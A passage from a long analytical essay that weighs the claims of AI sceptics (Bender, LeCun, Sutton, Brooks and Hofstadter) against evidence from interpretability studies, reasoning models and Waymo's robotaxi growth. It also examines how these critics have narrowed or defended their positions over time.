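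This is strong evidence against the claim that learning from sequences alone can never produce a model of whatever generated them. But Othello is a small world with exact rules, and 20 million games is a lot of training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues got a more mixed result from a network trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network almost always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map its answers implied, the map contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A network can perform very well with a flawed model of its world, and the flaws may not show until conditions change.

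### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Language is much messier than Othello, but researchers have begun similar experiments on commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a partial copy of the network out of *features*, patterns of activity that usually correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role. They used the copy to trace which features influenced which, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

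Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model was not simply choosing a word that often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople".

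Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude had also been trained with human feedback, so the result can't show what a model learns from text alone. But when the researchers swapped one state for another, Claude gave the new state's capital, which is hard to reconcile with the "haphazard" joining of words that the parrot paper described.

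Defenders can answer that the researchers, who already know what Texas is, attach the label "Texas" to a pattern of numbers. This is true, but it doesn't explain why changing the pattern has the effect one would expect from the label. Salvaggio offers another defence, which is that a language model has a model of its *own* world, made up of how people talk. A language model connected to a railway timetable can correctly report that a train has left, but to the model the train is only more text.

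This preserves the thesis about meaning but weakens the 2021 sentence. Someone who read in 2021 that a model's text had no grounding in "any model of the world" would not have guessed that a network might keep an accurate internal record of a game board and use it to choose moves. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, take a different approach. They say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not whether language models work, and they explicitly reject the idea that better performance is a reason to update the criticism. This is consistent, but it means that no improvement in performance could count against their position.

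### What the authors say now

Bender has not withdrawn the claim. In March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that language models do not really understand. That May she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which calls AI a con meant to enrich particular people. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview for the book's Spanish edition, Bender repeated that language models manipulate only form.

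Bender has kept the same wording but now applies it to systems outside the original argument. In 2020 Bender and Koller made a conditional claim about systems trained on form alone, and allowed that other training might teach some meaning. By 2026 Bender was applying the conclusion to commercial chatbots in general, many of which have learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code. Most critics in a similar position have instead narrowed their claims.

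Her statements about performance are easier to check. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is false, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did not match the best conventional planners by luck. She may have meant that nothing in the process is designed to produce true statements. That was a fair description of pre-training, but it fits reasoning training poorly because reasoning training rewards correct answers.

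In January 2026 Bender came close to saying outright that no result could change her mind about intelligence. Bender and Inie (2026) wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They quoted 1976 advice from Drew McDermott, who later introduced the renamed planning problems that Kambhampati used. McDermott told programmers to call part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. His advice is a good defence against misleading names. But McDermott also assumed that evidence could convince someone, and the Othello and Dallas experiments are attempts to provide such evidence.

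A week later, Bender argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. In November she repeated in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that readers imagine a mind behind the text and that there is none. She also dismissed warnings of extinction as the same story as promises of utopia. The policy demands she had described to Gulan (2026) start with privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise.

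Bender's co-authors have different priorities. Koller, who did not work on the parrot paper, has since helped to build tests of how well language models plan, using the same formal problems that Kambhampati's field uses. Gebru spends more time on harm and power. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces a podcast in which Gebru explains what language models are, then turns to the environmental damage from data centres that she says aren't really necessary.

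Mitchell defends the most modest claim. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026), she said that the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. She is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. People who think that models understand something can now point to how models handle planning problems and unfamiliar games, and to what happens inside the networks, as well as to fluent text.

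Some sympathisers now apply the slogan "stochastic parrot" to fewer systems. In *on flocks*, a later post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems in which several agents work together. He prefers to call those "stochastic flocks".

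## Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton: text is the wrong thing to learn from

Bender's argument is about what words mean, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are more concerned with what a machine has available to learn from. Both helped develop the methods behind language models, LeCun through his work on deep neural networks and Sutton through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They agree that an intelligent system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. The strongest version of their criticism is that text records what people have said about the world, so a system trained to continue it learns to predict what people would say rather than how the world would respond to its actions.

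### An object on a moving table

LeCun gave his best-known example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it was a "GPT 5000".

Chatbots now answer this question correctly, and often add that the object may slide or fall over if you push too suddenly. Many of them have trained on pictures, and the example has become famous, so a correct answer today doesn't prove that text alone was enough. But LeCun's premise was doubtful from the start, because physics textbooks commonly include an exercise on how fast a truck can accelerate before a box on its bed starts to slide. A model can also work out what happens on a table from many descriptions of trays, trains and ships,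 without reading about that exact situation.

LeCun used the example to argue more generally that text contains very little of what we know about the world. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a later version of the argument with numbers. A person would need 400,000 years to read the text that a language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries a megabyte per second, which comes to roughly 10^14 bytes. He concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence.

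Counting bytes is a poor way to make this point. V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's ideas, trained on about 100 years of video, or 10^15 to 10^16 bytes according to the summary site Stellar Moments. That is at least ten times what the four-year-old has seen, yet nobody claims that V-JEPA 2 understands the world as well as a four-year-old. Most of each video frame repeats the one before, while a single sentence can summarize hours of events. LeCun's argument is stronger for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how a wet glass feels just before it slips out of your hand. Such knowledge is very important for robots but much less so for answering questions.

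### One wrong token

LeCun's other argument is about how language models write. They are *autoregressive*, which means that they produce one token at a time, each based on the ones before it. In 2023 he set out the problem in a series of posts, which Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer:

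| Error rate per token | 100 tokens correct | 1,000 tokens correct | 10,000 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller, but said it could never remove the problem entirely. He thought the solution was to generate text a different way while keeping it fluent.

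Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. Whether the argument applies to real systems depends on its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and gets 1% of all tokens wrong. If the errors are independent, it will probably not write any perfect answers. If they all fall in the answers to the 100 hardest questions, the other 900 answers are perfect. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so you can't predict from it how many long answers will be right.

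Recovering from errors makes an even bigger difference. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, but a 10% chance at each later token of recovering, the chance that it is on track settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, whether the answer is 100 tokens long or 100,000. Real models don't have fixed rates like these, but their reasoning traces do often contain a false start followed by a correction, and only the final answer has to be right.

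LeCun could reply that a mistake the model can fix never took it outside the set of correct answers. The formula then holds, but *e* counts only the mistakes the model can't fix. These are rarer, and may become rarer still as models get better at checking their work. The formula alone no longer gives a reason to think long answers are hopeless.

Language models now write correct programs and plans so long that they would almost never be correct if 1% of tokens were uncorrected errors. To have an even chance of getting 10,000 tokens right without corrections, a model could make at most one error in about 14,000 tokens. A long correct answer therefore means that the model either rarely makes mistakes or repairs them. To find out which, Miranda suggests checking whether a formula that allows for recoverable errors fits the data better than LeCun's. Either explanation counts against the claim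 that autoregressive models are doomed.

Errors still accumulate to some extent, and models are less reliable on longer tasks, but developers seem able to keep reducing the problem. Under LeCun's formula, a model has to halve its error rate to manage answers twice as long. METR's horizons, which are only roughly comparable to answer length, have been doubling every few months.

LeCun was open about one of the assumptions, that errors are independent, but still drew a conclusion that depends on it. PPC Land reports that his slides for a seminar at New York University included the words "assuming independence of errors". According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he also told Fridman in 2024 that this was a strong assumption.

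### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

In the 2022 interview, LeCun called learning by prediction "our best shot" at machine intelligence and said that it had been unbelievably successful for language. He wanted to do something similar with video, which is harder. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, but a video clip could continue in infinitely many ways, and nobody knew how to represent them all properly.

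His answer is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the video instead of the pixels. As Stellar Moments describes it, training works like this:

1. Take a video and hide parts of it.
2. One network, called an encoder, turns the whole video into a list of numbers, its representation. Another encoder does the same for the version with parts missing.
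3. A further network tries to predict the representation of the whole video from the representation of the incomplete one.
4. Training adjusts the system to bring the prediction closer.

Suppose the video shows a car passing a tree on a windy day. Nobody can predict where every leaf will be a second later, so a system that has to predict pixels spends much of its effort on details it can't predict. A JEPA system can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the car's speed and direction.

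The encoders could make every prediction perfect by producing the same numbers for every video, but those numbers would be useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. In the early 1990s LeCun and his colleagues prevented it by also showing the network pairs of different images and pushing their representations apart, but this takes far too many pairs when the representations are large. He later preferred methods that make the representations informative without such pairs, and said that one of them, VICReg, excited him more than anything else in machine learning in 15 years.

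LeCun wants a system of this kind to predict the results of actions too, so that a machine could use it as a world model for planning. The machine would predict the results of several sequences of actions, choose the best sequence, take its first step, observe the result and plan again. Engineers have calculated rocket trajectories in a similar way since the 1960s, but with hand-built models. LeCun's favourite illustration is a driver beside a cliff. A driver who can predict that turning the wheel would send the car over the edge doesn't have to try it, whereas a trial-and-error learner with no world model would have to drive off thousands of times to learn this.

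This planner also makes its predictions one after another, and its mistakes would compound if it didn't check them against the world after each step. A programming assistant that runs its code after each change gets the same kind of correction, so the contrast with language models is less sharp than LeCun suggests.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now has a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also says that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models were still brittle.

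AMI has shown little of its work. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference panel that the company would talk about its work when it was ready. He later confirmed by email that the company had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the same panel, reports that AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. The company was less than a year old, so its silence isn't evidence that JEPA has failed. But LeCun is comparing the known faults of language models with an alternative whose faults outsiders can't yet examine.

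LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. On 16 September he told an audience in Paris that the models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and he dismissed warnings of extinction partly for that reason (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026).

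LeCun's claims about what language models do badly have changed more. In October The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reported him saying that language "turns out to be easy". He said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics because they are predictable, unlike most of the real world. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that errors compound. One wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, so compounding errors should do the most damage in coding and mathematics.

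"Predictable" is also an odd word for new mathematics. A better explanation for the models' success is that a computer can check the answers, so developers can train the models on them. LeCun would still have a reasonable point about the physical world, where checking is slower and mistakes do more harm.

LeCun's evidence in October was that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car had reached "level five", the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. In 2022 he had said simply that we didn't have self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so his argument now depends on the higher standard. He has narrowed his claims about both the table and the cars. He first said that a machine trained on text would never learn a basic fact about objects, and he now relies on tasks that require moving among them.

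### Sutton on goals and experience

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that many people cite in defence of scaling. In it, he argues that general methods using more and more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with researchers' own knowledge built in. Many who cite the essay were surprised when, in September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were the wrong starting point. Patel's interview, *Richard Sutton*, is useful partly because Patel disagreed with much of what Sutton said.

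Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so by his definition a system without a goal isn't intelligent. In his view, predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, only what a person would probably have said. The model therefore can't detect during a conversation that it was wrong, and it doesn't learn from an unexpected reply.

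In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system acts, observes the result, receives a reward and changes what it does. The reward may come much later, as in chess, where the player finds out who won only at the end. Sutton helped to solve this problem with *temporal difference learning*. In chess, the system learns to estimate its chance of winning as it plays, without having to copy a human player. If a capture raises the estimate from 50% to 70%, the increase immediately reinforces the capture.

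Sutton also denied that language models have a world model, saying that they mimic people, who do have one. The Othello network is evidence against the general claim, because it learned to track the board from random games, with no skilled players to mimic. Sutton's narrower point is that a model should predict the results of its own actions and learn when its predictions are wrong, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do in use.

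Patel's best reply was that developers already apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton largely agreed, saying that such models "can have a goal to find the proof". But he said mathematics was different because it was a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

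That exception is significant because reasoning training, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, supplies a goal, a right answer and a form of experience. Programming widens the exception, since a model that runs unfamiliar software observes the result rather than deriving it from axioms. Sutton's description fits pre-training well, but it leaves out the kind of training that has brought much of the recent progress.

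It also matters where that training starts. Patel suggested that imitating people lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A network with random parameters would almost never solve an Olympiad problem, so it would learn almost nothing from its failures. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge could work in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers find it hard to abandon that approach. He cited AlphaZero, which became better at Go than its predecessor AlphaGo by learning without human games. But few jobs can be practiced as Go can, with millions of easily repeated attempts and a clear result each time.

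LeCun, by contrast, doubts reinforcement learning. In 2022 he complained that a reward is a single number that arrives only occasionally, so a system needs a huge number of attempts to learn anything complicated. He expected reinforcement learning to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn world models. Reasoning models apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on text, the starting point Sutton rejects, and they have improved faster than earlier models. Each man seems to have underestimated how much the part he doubted could contribute.

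Sutton did say that language models had surprised him, because he hadn't expected neural networks to be so effective at language, which had "seemed different". But he counted this as a victory for simple, general methods, and still predicted that systems which learn from experience would eventually replace language models. He also said he was content to be out of step with his field for decades.

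Of Sutton's arguments, the one about learning on the job has held up best. A new employee gradually learns what the clients like and how the company works, and nobody could have taught all of it beforehand. A language model can keep notes or reread earlier messages, but normal use doesn't change its parameters. Patel thinks this is the core of Sutton's case, and that Sutton expects learning on the job to require a new architecture. One could test this by giving a model the same job for a year and measuring whether it improves as much as a person does. If notes and occasional retraining were enough, Sutton would be wrong about the need to start again.

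## Rodney Brooks: technology arrives later than promised

While LeCun and Sutton have theories about what a machine needs to become intelligent, Rodney Brooks is more interested in how long technologies take to arrive. He built humanoid robots at MIT, co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now makes warehouse robots at Robust AI. He argues that people can learn very little from a good demonstration about when a technology will be widely used. Someone still has to make it reliable, set up supply chains and support customers, and people have to change their habits.

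In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) gives rough estimates of how long technology takes to develop and spread. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Successful software then usually takes another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. Hype moves much faster, and Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts because they assume everything else will keep up with it.

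Brooks's own experience of self-driving cars fits this pattern. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's self-driving cars. By August 2026 Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars in the city.

When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his essay. Past delays are a good reason to start from a slow estimate, but they can't rule out exceptions.

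### Dates and labels

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He explained in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. He promised to review the list every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Each prediction has one or more of these labels:

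- **NET 2028** ("no earlier than") means that it will not happen before 2028.
- **BY 2031** means that it will happen by 2031.
- **NIML** ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

When Brooks gives a prediction both a NET ("no earlier than") date and a BY date, the two dates form a window. For example, he predicted that a major city would clear parked cars and human drivers from a sizeable area to make room for driverless cars, no earlier than 2027 but by 2031. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

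### The 2026 reviews

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". By contrast, most of the critics discussed so far have had to explain why progress was faster than they expected.

In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) decided seven more predictions before their dates had passed:

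| Prediction | Label | Why Brooks decided it early |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 |
| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | NET 2027 | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | The share in 2025 was under 8.5% |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No robot could reliably do even one |
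| Robots carry packages from the van to inside the front door | NET 2028 | Nobody had given a plausible demonstration |
| Paying customers regularly fly to orbit | NET 2027 | The man who had paid for two of the three private flights now ran NASA |
| Sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |

Brooks marked the six "no earlier than" (NET) predictions as correct because the events were not going to happen before the dates he had given. He admitted that his prediction about sub-orbital flights had been too optimistic.

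This left 19 predictions open, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime" and none with a date before 2030, so Brooks dropped the long tables from his yearly reviews. He will still write about the three fields every January and return to individual predictions when their dates come up.

### Fifty cities before 2028

Brooks used Waymo's growth to reach his early verdict on the 50 cities. The company served three US cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it would add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. That would make ten by the end of 2026, and Brooks didn't see how Waymo could then reach 50 in a single year.

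Waymo grew faster than that:

| Date | US cities with Waymo service |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 10 |
| Early September 2026 | 14 |
| Early November 2026 | 15 |

The March count comes from TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026), the September count from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and the November count from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* also gives a count of 15.

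In his July review, Brooks still expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year, although it had already done so in March. Earlier in July, Quartz (2026) had listed eleven cities with service and four more where Waymo was about to start driverless operations.

Brooks will probably still be right. To prove him wrong, Waymo would need to add 35 cities by the end of 2027, and it added ten in 2026. Even if it tripled its total again, it would have 45, five too few. But that is much closer than one would expect from his argument about a fivefold increase, and rival companies could add cities that Waymo doesn't serve.

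The count also makes the service sound more widespread than it is. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) says that Waymo covers only part of each city. Waymo (2026) gives its Las Vegas service area in October as 24 square miles. Brooks says the company also stopped driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents.

The number of rides is probably a better measure of growth. UA.News reports that Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on course to reach a million a week by the end of 2026. If it misses that target, Brooks will have another example of a late promise, but few transport services grow tenfold in two years.

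### A taxi that picks you up anywhere

In 2018 Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not concede that his prediction had failed, because people still help the cars.

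Brooks describes three groups of helpers. Customer agents talk to passengers and take reports of problems. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and give it instructions, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers find jobs through an app called Honk and do things like shut a door that a passenger left open.

This help matters most when something goes wrong across a whole city. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The software can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that they had to wait for answers and blocked some of the junctions. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) connects the city's scrutiny of driverless cars to power-cut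 failures and to traffic jams on 4 July.

Waymo describes its remote agents' help as advice. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) summarises a letter in which the company told a US senator that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. They usually reply within seconds, and the car can reject their suggestions. According to Waymo, nobody has ever driven one of its taxis remotely on American roads. Tangermann notes in *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines* that agents may still choose a lane or propose a path, which he considers major decisions.

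Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, though Brooks reports a belief that they do so every few miles. The company's figures still put a limit on the amount of help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than a minute and a half for each of the 500,000 weekly rides. This estimate relies on Waymo's numbers and leaves out the customer agents and gig workers, but it suggests that software does nearly all the driving.

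Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean that nobody would have to intervene, which would rule out a taxi that needs even a minute of remote advice. This definition fairly describes what companies were promising, but his prediction did not mention remote help. He calls the condition implicit, and began to stress it only once the services were running.

His complaint about pick-up points is stronger because his original prediction included free choice of location. Brooks writes that Waymo decides where to collect him and rarely drops him at his house. On a ride in the summer of 2026, it left him somewhere else even after he spent over 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. He lives on a very steep hill, so his experience may not be typical. A strict judge could still leave this prediction open, but most passengers would probably say that the service has arrived.

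Since 2025 Brooks has put such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he predicted but, in his view, are not what the companies promised. He also applies it to flying cars, where his argument is stronger. In 2018 "flying car" meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly. Companies now use the name to promote electric helicopters with no wheels.

He applies the category inconsistently to taxis. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50 cities, and said that this made his prediction easier to refute. In the same post he argued that his forecasts about driverless taxis had been accurate, partly because the services relied on remote help. The concession about the 50 cities did not put that prediction at risk, since Waymo operated in far fewer than 50. His case would have been much weaker if he had made the same concession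 about pick-up points.

### The next big thing

Brooks asks himself whether he saw language models coming and answers, "No and yes." He had predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. ChatGPT became it in 2023, and the paper that introduced its underlying network design dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

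Brooks is still generous to himself here, because he predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the same review. His prediction was also so broad that almost any popular new method could have satisfied it.

Brooks judged his prediction about conversational agents more harshly. In 2018 he predicted an agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and thought people would be using such agents by 2025. In early 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT had achieved half of this, since its conversation wasn't repetitive, but said its memory was limited to the text in front of it. In 2026 he concluded he had been too optimistic. He now thinks such an agent needs a memory for past events and probably a model that keeps updating itself.

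Many judges would have counted this prediction as correct. By 2025 popular chatbots could save facts about a user and bring them up in later conversations, and the 2018 prediction did not specify how an agent should carry context. Brooks raised the standard again, as he had with taxis, but this time doing so deprived him of a success. He seems to care more about being consistently sceptical of new technology than about protecting his own score.

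Brooks has changed his mind about using language models for programming. When he first used ChatGPT, he asked it how to adapt a compiler to Apple's new chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. In January 2026 he wrote that specialised coding assistants no longer caused him this sort of problem, and that they had made "real progress" in an important but narrow field. He now accepts that these assistants are useful, but he still thinks that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer and may or may not be true.

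Brooks credits the improvement largely to better control of the models. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote. "Boxing things in does." But more training often clearly does help. Reasoning training, for instance, let language models solve many of Kambhampati's renamed block problems.

### Five predictions for 2036

Brooks's view about control comes from a new set of predictions he made in March 2025. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks described what he expected by the start of 2036:

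- **Quantum computers** will succeed by directly imitating physical systems, mainly in physics and materials research.
- **Self-driving cars** in the US will depend on Waymo and Amazon's company Zoox, and how often people have to intervene will determine whether they make money.
- **Humanoid robots** will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands, and without new kinds of mechanism they will be unsafe to walk near people.
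- **Neural computation** will have several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- **Language models** will need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in", and companies will compete over that machinery. The models that can explain which data led to an answer will be key to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid.

Developers now surround many models with tools and checks, so the part about machinery looks right so far, but it's unclear how little machinery would count against Brooks. The part about explanations is also hard to judge. He mentions the links that Google's Gemini gives with its answers as an early sign. These links can help a reader check a claim, but they don't show which of the model's training data produced it.

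The prediction about humanoid robots is bolder, and people in the field dispute it. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that Brooks's September 2025 essay against today's humanoids caused a furor among roboticists and that the researcher Chris Paxton disagreed with it. The prediction is also hard to test because "pathetic" has no agreed measure, and Brooks himself says that robot hands could improve markedly and still be pathetic. The 2018 list had its faults, but most of its entries named an event and a year.

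### Marking his own work

Most of the 2018 predictions that Brooks has marked as correct in 2026 say that something would *not* happen before a certain year. Slow progress can never make such a prediction wrong, so a correct mark can be weak evidence that he judged the pace of change well. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share is below 10%. In July 2026 he called this a "solid prediction" and, in the next sentence, "probably wildly optimistic".

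He says much the same about Mars. He predicted that no one on Mars would be using supplies sent ahead of them before 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. He now considers both dates wildly optimistic, but expects to mark the predictions as "not wrong" when the years arrive. He can therefore be too optimistic overall and still score well.

A forecaster who only wants to be marked correct should choose the earliest possible year, because "NET 2020" (no earlier than 2020) is true whenever "NET 2036" is. Counting correct predictions therefore gives Brooks no extra credit for choosing later, riskier dates. Probabilities would show whether he thought an early arrival was slightly unlikely or almost impossible, but he doesn't give any.

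Many of Brooks's predictions responded to promises companies were already making, so they mainly test whether those promises were realistic. They are less useful for judging whether he can spot a technology that will grow unexpectedly fast. He didn't foresee language models or the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which rose from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026. He openly says he missed the Falcon 9 growth, but it doesn't count against him because he had made no prediction about it.

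Brooks also decides for himself what the wording of his predictions means. In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader wanted him to use an independent forecasting site. Another complained that his standard for self-driving was so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would satisfy it. The complaint is a little unfair, since Brooks had at least put the condition about pick-up points in writing. But of the predictions that fast progress could have refuted, the one about pick-up points came closest to failing, and an outside judge might well have marked it wrong.

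Still, few people who make predictions about technology keep any record of them. Brooks has not changed the wording of his since 2018, so anyone can compare it with his later comments and disagree with his marks. He also kept a list of 20 predictions that major executives had made about self-driving cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says that none has come true. He chose and judged that list himself too, but the gap between the executives' record and his own is too large for generous marking to explain.

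Brooks was right to distrust those dates, though he has sometimes been too pessimistic since. In January 2023 he wrote that progress would be "even slower than I thought five years ago", as quoted by Slashdot. This was about a month after ChatGPT's release and before Waymo's rapid growth.

Brooks's 19 open predictions have years left to run, so he could still make them more informative by giving each one a probability. He could also let a panel decide disputed cases, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet.

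## Critics who conceded, and critics whose tests were passed

Marcus, Bender, LeCun and Brooks have all kept their core claims. In 2023, Douglas Hofstadter publicly gave up much of what he had claimed, although he had never made a bet or set a test that could have forced him to.

### Hofstadter and the fried eggs

In 2018 Hofstadter published an essay in The Atlantic called "The Shallowness of Google Translate". One of his test passages describes a couple who own two of everything, such as his car and her car. French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. A good translator adds words to show whose car is whose. Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the point of the passage. Hofstadter concluded that the program handled words without understanding what they were about. He accepted that a machine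 might understand language one day, but wrote that if human translators ever became obsolete, it would badly shake his respect for the human mind.

In June 2022 Hofstadter described in The Economist how he and a colleague had tried nonsense questions on GPT-3. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. It also gave a date for the Golden Gate Bridge's second crossing of Egypt. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. The test was a little unfair, since GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and a list of questions normally continues with answers. Users had found in 2020 that it would reject many silly questions if the prompt gave it that option.

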